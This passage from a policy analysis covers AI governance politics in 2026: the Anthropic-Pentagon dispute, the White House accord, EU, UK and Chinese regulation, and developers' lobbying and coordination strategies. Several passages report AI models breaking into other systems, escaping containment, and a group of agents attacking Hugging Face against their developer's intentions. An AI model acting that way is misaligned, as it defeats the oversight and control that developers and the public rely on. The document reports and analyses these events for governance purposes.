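The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, disclosed that summer, looks more serious than the jailbreak of Fable that Anthropic described, but no public order took OpenAI's models offline. No such order followed Anthropic's own break-ins, which were disclosed the same summer, so officials were not using every available reason to act against the company. The jailbreak also affected a model that the public could use, while the break-ins happened during testing.

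### The September accord

On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military systems, Amodei joined other technology executives for lunch with Trump at the White House. The same day, the White House published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Trump released it under a different title, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

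The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. Outside assessors would evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

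When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reported. Seven months earlier, he had called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI left open whether Congress should later turn its commitments into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the voluntary approach but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

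Hostility towards Anthropic had begun to fade much earlier. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model that can find serious software flaws, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The government was still fighting Anthropic in court, but it apparently needed the model enough to work with the company.

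Anthropic had not become noticeably more aligned with the administration by then. It still defended its two restrictions and kept funding campaigns for AI safeguards. Its return to the White House therefore suggests that a company can recover some access by being useful, without changing its politics. But an invitation commits the government to little. Anthropic had regained access to the president, but the designation remained in force and still barred it from supplying military systems.

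### Four explanations

Politics cannot fully explain the dispute, because Anthropic refused a term the department wanted in all its AI contracts. A buyer can reasonably choose another supplier when negotiations fail. The refusal therefore explains the loss of military contracts, and the D.C. Circuit accepted it as the reason for the exclusion. It does not explain most of the wider sanctions, because Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

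There was also a possible security problem. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration. Michael's main example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it.

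The security explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's behavior. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael tried to finalize a contract after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. Officials might have believed that a signed contract would remove the danger, but their lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what it signed.

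Political alignment best explains the language of the February posts and why the sanctions reached beyond the military. It explains the timing less well, because Anthropic had supported AI regulation for years, including while it was winning clearances and contracts from the same administration. Its politics may have turned an ordinary contract dispute into a public punishment without causing the dispute. That would fit the tariff study, in which donations shifted a company's chances but did not decide most applications.

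The pattern may also be partly due to Trump himself. In August 2025 he demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then praised him after they met. Within weeks the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company. Quick reversals like this depend on personal relationships as well as party loyalty, and another president might use the same powers differently.

The Biden administration also faced complaints of political treatment. During Biden's presidency, the Federal Communications Commission denied Musk's company Starlink about $885 million in rural internet subsidies. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, called the decision part of a campaign against Musk and pointed to Biden's remark that Musk's foreign ties were "worthy of being looked at". But the agency had first rejected the application in August 2022, three months before that remark, and said Starlink had not shown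 that it could deliver the promised speeds.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Anthropic both refused the contract term and criticised the government in public, so its case alone cannot show how much each mattered. Companies that did only one of these would provide a better test.

| Situation | If the contract dispute explains the treatment | If a security fear explains it | If political alignment explains it |
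|---|---|---|---|
| An ally of the president quietly refuses the term | It loses the military contract | The military excludes it from sensitive systems | It gets an exception or a mild response |
| A critic of the president accepts the term | It keeps the contract | It keeps the contract unless testing finds a problem | It still faces sanctions |
| A disfavoured company wins back the president's goodwill but keeps its terms | It stays out of military work | It stays out of sensitive systems | Officials lift the designation |

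Anthropic's position after the September meeting comes closest to the last row. The department was still excluding it, which fits the contract and security explanations better than simple favouritism. But the department was also defending that decision in court, and may have kept the exclusion to avoid weakening its case. If officials drop the designation once the dispute ends, without any change in Anthropic's terms or technology, the security explanation will look much weaker.

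Internal records could provide evidence sooner. Emails from before February 27 might show who proposed the government-wide ban and whether security staff had asked for it. Full contracts would show whether other developers obtained limits that the department denied Anthropic. The evidence behind the June export order would show whether officials had tested rival models for the same flaws, and what they did if those models failed.

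## Comparison of the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

American politics has some unusual features, including the Senate's 60-vote rule, the fight over preemption and unlimited election spending by super PACs. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have none of these, but they deal with the same developers or very similar ones. A pattern that also appears there probably has a more general cause.

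### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI by how people used it, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. Ministers had already been discussing general-purpose AI for about a year when ChatGPT's release made that work more urgent. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after the release. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and voted for duties on all developers of "foundation models".

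The strongest opposition came from countries with their own developers, such as France with Mistral and Germany with Aleph Alpha. Both companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. The three governments worried that a strict law would stop Europe from producing rivals to the American companies.

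The Council's voting rules made this opposition hard to ignore. To block a law, at least four member states that together have more than 35% of the EU's population must refuse to support it. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more state of any size.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Only developers of the most powerful models, normally those above the Act's compute threshold, must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Mistral's published models were then well below that threshold. The law also lets developers show that they comply by following a code of practice. This resembles the self-regulation that the three governments wanted, except that developers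 can be fined if they do not comply.

All 27 member states approved the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that the company had presented itself as Europe's alternative to American technology. Mistral was only about seven months old when the three governments began supporting its position. A small company can therefore have great influence if ministers see it as a national champion, though Mistral changed the duties without stopping the regulation.

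### The code of practice

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025, more than two months late.

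Researchers therefore wrote the text themselves, which gave them a much more direct influence than sending comments to an American agency would. But developers also had separate workshops with the lead experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that these workshops gave developers privileged access. The third draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, and the final safety chapter mainly covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Lobbying may have narrowed the list, but Bengio and some of the other experts were already most worried about catastrophic risks.

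OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do. Signing gives limited protection. European Parliament Research notes that only official European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

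### American pressure and the digital omnibus

Pressure to weaken the AI Act came from the US government and from European companies. In February 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation of AI. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, also asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused in July. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying part of the Act in a package called the digital omnibus.

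The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, June 29, 2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
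| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on tools that make sexual images of people without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

American pressure does not explain this pattern well. The rules that matter most to American frontier developers kept their dates, while the postponed rules also apply to many European businesses. The EU also had a practical reason for the delay, because its standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU mostly bought itself time. American pressure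 may still have made the Commission more cautious about enforcement, which a timetable would not show.

### EU enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose AI began on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum for a violation.

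The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers did not get the safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company's relations with officials can therefore affect its treatment under a procedural law too, although cooperating with a regulator is different from sharing its politics.

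OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had to answer questions about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed since. A panel of independent scientists contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

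Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish some of the most serious incidents so far. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but by early December it had announced no fine or recall. Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

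### Why the UK has not passed a frontier AI law

Labour won the 2024 British election with a majority of more than 170 seats, having promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* a year later that the government had not kept the promise. By December 2026, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, it still had not. Ministers had never introduced a bill, so the delay was not the result of Parliament blocking one.

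The Guardian reported in February 2025 that UK ministers had delayed the frontier AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Copyright was another early reason for the delay. That spring, the House of Lords held up a separate data bill by repeatedly voting to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. A frontier AI bill would have given the Lords another chance to insist on this.

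By autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that Britain did not need a law. He said that it lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The lawyer John Buyers, whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

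Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Getty Images faced a similar problem when it sued the developer Stability AI for copying its pictures. It dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK.

In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so British rules could cut the country off from new models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A company's threat to leave is more credible in a medium-sized market because the company would lose fewer sales. But the argument is weaker for duties that developers already have elsewhere. For example, if Britain adopted California's incident-reporting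 requirements, developers would have little extra work.

Some of Reynolds's own party want a law. Seven of the 11 members of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees his department, are Labour. In November, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a release. The committee can criticise ministers in public but cannot make them introduce a bill. The cabinet is a very strong veto point, although Britain has fewer veto points than the United States.

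In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, incidents have drawn attention but have not led to a frontier AI law. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI, Burnham announced four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to legislation (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*).

### What the AI Security Institute does without a law

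The UK government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). They test leading models, often before release, for abilities that could help someone hack computers or make biological weapons. They also try to defeat the models' safeguards and tell developers about the weaknesses they find. The institute also publishes research and free testing software.

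The UK's AI Security Institute gives ministers a source of evidence besides the companies. It has almost three times as many specialists as the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office has staff, though that unit is only part of the office. But the institute has no legal right to test a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse. The institute also cannot stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

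The UK government may get stronger powers another way, through a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. On October 19, it proposed an amendment to the bill meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, with further rules to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers write secondary legislation themselves, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not change it.

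Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be hard to reconcile with Reynolds's later rejection of mandatory testing. It would also let ministers choose which companies to inspect, and because Britain has few veto points, developers could worry about unequal treatment.

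### Who regulates AI in China

In China, Communist Party leaders set priorities and ministries turn them into rules. The most important regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The CAC is especially concerned with controlling information, while the industry and science ministries care more about growth.

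China's national legislature very rarely rejects what the leadership wants, but disagreement elsewhere can still slow a law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. The country has relied mainly on narrower rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must normally register it:

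1. The company tests the model and prepares documents on its training data and safeguards.
2. It submits these to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model itself.
3. The national CAC reviews the application.
4. If the CAC accepts the application, the service goes on a public list. There were 346 services on the list by the end of March 2025.

China calls this process "filing", but it works much like licensing because a company is not supposed to launch until officials accept its application.

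A Chinese technical document from 2024 sets out what companies should test. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or the socialist system. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

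China's rules mostly concern the content that models produce for the public. They do much less to address models that help hackers or escape from tests, and the main rules on generative AI exempt systems not offered to the public. National standards bodies have published guidance that covers loss of control, but it is voluntary. China can therefore regulate chatbots strictly while leaving frontier developers fairly free in their internal work.

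### Drafts, experts and companies in China

Chinese regulators also publish drafts and ask for comments. The CAC released its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. The final version, published in July, was considerably less strict.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve its accuracy |
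| Forbidden output | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Systems not offered to the public | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No specific amount; officials use penalties in other laws |

Public comments may have contributed to the changes, since companies and academics had criticised the draft. But six other government bodies issued the final rules jointly with the CAC. They included the bodies responsible for industry and economic planning, and they may have insisted on changes anyway. The CAC does not normally publish all the comments it receives, so researchers cannot match requests to changes as they do for American rules.

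Experts and companies also influence China's rules before a draft appears. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes scholars, think tanks, journalists and company researchers debating ideas that ministries later use. For example, the rules on synthetic media use the term "deep synthesis", which researchers at the technology company Tencent had promoted as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake". Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a complete model AI law in 2023, though the government was free to ignore it.

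Public anger can lead to regulation in China too. In 2020, a magazine investigation showed how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to take safety risks. Rules that took effect in 2022 required companies to protect workers when assigning jobs by algorithm. Unlike officials in a democracy, Chinese officials can censor a scandal if they don't want it to become a political issue.

### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

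In October 2020, Jack Ma, who founded the online shopping company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, officials stopped his financial company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), 4% of its 2019 sales in China.

Regulators soon put pressure on other companies. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in June 2021 despite regulators' concerns about data security. Within days, the CAC opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, it fined the company about $1.2 billion.

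Chinese regulators had legitimate reasons to act. Alibaba had pressured merchants not to sell on rival websites, and Ant's rapid growth in lending worried financial officials before Jack Ma's speech. The competition regulator also fined the food delivery company Meituan for conduct similar to Alibaba's and published draft rules for the whole sector for comment. But merchants and competitors had complained about Alibaba for years, so politics may best explain why the government acted when it did.

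Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) explains why Chinese enforcement swings so sharply. While leaders support large companies, regulators are reluctant to confront them. Once leaders signal displeasure, many agencies act at once to show loyalty, and enforcement goes far enough to strain the economy. Leaders then ease the pressure. By 2022, with growth slowing, they were promising to support technology companies again, and in February 2025 Ma attended a meeting between Xi and business leaders.

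The crackdown suggests that official support today offers an AI developer little long-term protection. In January 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was invited to comment on a draft of the government's annual report at a meeting with the premier, but Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had also been a celebrated entrepreneur before 2020. Alibaba publicly thanked the government after its fine, whereas Anthropic sued over the sanctions against it and won in one of two courts. Chinese law allows companies to challenge penalties, but a large company that depends on officials' goodwill has strong reasons not to.

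### Which political determinants are general

The table compares the three systems with the United States at the national level.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main veto points** | Committee chairs, the 60-vote rule and the president | The Commission, the Parliament and a blocking minority of states | The cabinet; the House of Lords can delay bills | Party leaders; ministries can delay one another |
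| **Route by which research enters** | Hearings, public comments and congressional staff | Expert drafters and the scientific panel | The AI Security Institute and parliamentary committees | Scholars' drafts, standards bodies and company researchers |
| **Room to single out a firm** | Wide through contracts and export controls, with court review | Moderate; the Commission chooses whom to investigate under published rules, with court review | Limited so far, but the cybersecurity bill could widen it | Very wide, with little protection from courts |
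| **Usual trigger of action** | Incidents and scandals; for executive action, also disputes with the president | Planned legislation, sometimes changed by new products | Incidents and American policy | Leaders' priorities and scandals that officials allow |

Companies influenced the details of regulation in the United States, the EU and China, so super PACs and American lobbying rules cannot fully explain this influence. Support for national champions is also common. French ministers defended Mistral much as American politicians defend their own industry against China.

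The prospect of conflicting regional laws can encourage a central law, but regional laws that already exist can obstruct one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act partly to stop the EU's 27 countries from writing different rules, and few of them already had AI laws that it could displace. In the United States, states passed laws first, which made a national standard harder to negotiate.

### Why four cases cannot isolate one cause

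The number of veto points does not predict which of these governments have binding national or EU-wide rules for general-purpose or generative AI.

| | Many veto points | Few veto points |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | European Union | China |
| **No such rules** | United States | United Kingdom |

Having leading developers at home does not predict whether a government has binding rules either. The United States and China both have leading developers, but only China has binding rules. Veto points and domestic developers may still matter, since other differences could hide their effects.

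With only four cases, an irrelevant factor can also match the outcome perfectly. For example, the two countries without rules are the two where most people speak English, which is not a plausible reason for lacking AI regulation. Just five yes-or-no differences, such as whether a country is a democracy or has a large home market, produce 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them.

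The governments also influence one another. British ministers delayed their bill partly because of the US government, so the United States and the United Kingdom are not independent examples of a government choosing not to legislate. The category "binding rules" is also crude, because it groups China's rules, which mainly control public content, with the EU's, whose heaviest duties concern severe risks.

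Researchers can learn more by following one government over time, because much of its political system stays the same. Labour has had a large majority in Britain since 2024, so if it introduces a frontier AI bill before the next election, the reason will not be a change in its power to pass bills. Cabinet papers and interviews could then help show whether Burnham's arrival, an incident or a change in American policy led ministers to act.

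## What the evidence implies for developers' engagement with government

Developers deal with all of these governments at once, and they can do so in eight main ways: share research and testify, back a particular bill, seek one federal standard, fund elections, build ties with the executive branch, go to court, make voluntary commitments, or act jointly with rivals. Hardly any research measures how well these strategies work for AI companies, so the advice below is a set of predictions to test.

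### Sharing research and testifying

A developer that publishes research or testifies hopes that officials will use its facts when they write rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures that outsiders could not collect, including the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

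The experiments with state legislators suggest that such information will attract attention and may win some cosponsors, but they do not show that it changes votes on a bill that large companies are fighting over. Officials have good reason to discount evidence that always favours the company supplying it. A developer can earn more trust by choosing its measures in advance and continuing to publish the results even when they get worse.

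Testimony about general benefits may fail when the audience has a specific worry. Quartz (2025) reports that Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who later co-founded a coalition promoting AI, told officials in Chandler, Arizona, that a proposed data centre would help the city's economy. Residents were more concerned about electricity bills and water, and the city council rejected the project unanimously.

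### Backing a bill and keeping a steady position

A developer that endorses a bill can reassure undecided legislators and gain a say in the details, but an endorsement does not guarantee that the bill becomes law. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before the governor signed it in 2025, but its earlier, cautious support for SB 1047 did not prevent a veto. An endorsement is most informative when the bill would substantially burden the company and its passage is still in doubt.

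A company's earlier positions also affect how seriously officials take its support. The table is based on a record of developers' positions up to July 2025, compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

| Developer | EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public position found | None listed | Opposed |
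| Google | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk | Industry groups with ties to it opposed the bill | Supported |
| Meta | Lobbied for lighter duties and an exemption for open-source models | Opposed through industry groups | Supported |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken duties on models like GPT-4 | None listed | Supported |
| xAI | No public position found | None listed | No public position found |

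OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act in the same year that Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The two positions can be reconciled, since Altman wanted licences only for the most capable models. But a European official who knew about both would have had reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI really wanted.

Companies can also have good reasons to change their minds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls because they "felt like all that was possible", but said these were not enough. His later proposals for legislation, outlined in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Legislators can compare these proposals with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated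 in October, which critics considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Legislators may not notice that developers disagree. Although developers were split over preemption, Senator Thom Tillis told Quartz at the end of 2025 that the AI industry was "sort of operating as one". A developer whose view differs from its rivals' therefore needs to put that view in writing, under its own name.

### Seeking one federal standard

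Google, Meta and OpenAI backed preemption in 2025 to avoid following several sets of state rules, but by December 2026 the leading proposals in Congress would have left stronger state rules in place.

A developer that mainly wants less paperwork may do better to ask the states and the federal government to accept the same reports than to seek preemption. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* made a similar proposal in September 2026, calling for common measurements and incident reporting protocols across countries. Shared reports would not satisfy a developer that wants weaker duties, so offering them without preemption would help show whether developers want less paperwork or weaker duties.

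### Election money and access to the president

Companies spend money on elections to help allies win or to deter opponents, as in the campaign against Alex Bores in New York. The AI super PACs did badly in close races, and nobody has measured whether their spending deters legislators from sponsoring bills.

Political spending also gives critics something to campaign against. Bores told Quartz that he was happy to be on "the wrong side of this PAC". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that AI companies "flood the zone with money". Developers should therefore consider the opposition their spending creates as well as the support it gains.

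Good relations with the president can bring a developer contracts, exemptions or a quick meeting when something goes wrong, but they don't necessarily win his support for regulation. When Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for more government oversight in September 2026, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He did so despite Greg Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump super PAC, which may have helped OpenAI in other ways.

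This fits the tariff study, in which donations helped companies with their own applications. Access may do less to change a president's general policy. Anthropic's return to the White House over Mythos suggests that technical usefulness may also last longer than personal favour.

### Going to court

A lawsuit can overturn an unlawful measure and make officials more careful next time. Anthropic won one case against its supply-chain designations and lost the other. Courts seem most useful when officials have gone beyond a law's purpose or skipped a required step. They are less willing to interfere in what the military buys.

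Litigation can also bring out evidence that lobbying would not. Anthropic's California case put the government's internal memo and the under secretary's friendly email on the public record. But customers may leave long before a court rules. A developer should therefore start recording how officials treat it and its rivals as soon as a dispute begins, and keep working with agencies that are not involved.

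### Making voluntary commitments

A company may make a voluntary commitment to earn trust, provide a model for later laws or persuade legislators that no law is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

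A later assessment shows how much the terms of access matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

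METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know more than they would without an assessment, but they still have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check.

Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A developer could partly answer this objection by giving evaluators a contractual right to report publicly any promise it breaks, but supporting a law that made the promise binding would answer it better.

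### The antitrust suit over slowing AI

Some commitments make commercial sense only if rivals make them too, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors. In his September essay, Amodei therefore proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked AI progress. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI agents could act together against their developer's intentions. He wanted to give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without halting training.

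Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly welcomed the proposals.

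Six days later, on September 18, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

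The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. This is consistent with US law, which generally lets competitors lobby together for an arrangement that it would forbid them to make privately.

The case raises two main legal questions:

- **Did the companies make an agreement?** The plaintiffs point to the executives' statements on September 12 and to a July statement by senior employees about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But companies can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and courts normally require more than similar behaviour.
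- **Would safety justify an agreement?** In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. A court could treat a slowdown in the same way. The developers could reply that a shared safety standard improves the product, and courts do allow many industries to set such standards.

Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused.

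### Why a waiver looks unlikely

Both parties tend to distrust large companies, which makes a waiver harder to get. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. By October, the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

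Developers may not need an antitrust waiver for much of the joint safety work they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance.

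Guidance is also a more realistic request. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Developers could ask for examples that distinguish sharing test results or incident reports, which does little to restrict competition, from agreeing on when to release a product.

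### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

In late November, OpenAI made a more specific proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

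OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads N words and gives each word that actually comes next a probability p. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the N words, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. At a probability of 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a level that developers agreed not to go below without better safeguards.

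Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but argued that loss fails to measure much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore end the first stage at the agreed loss and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, much as developers can stay below the compute thresholds in current laws.

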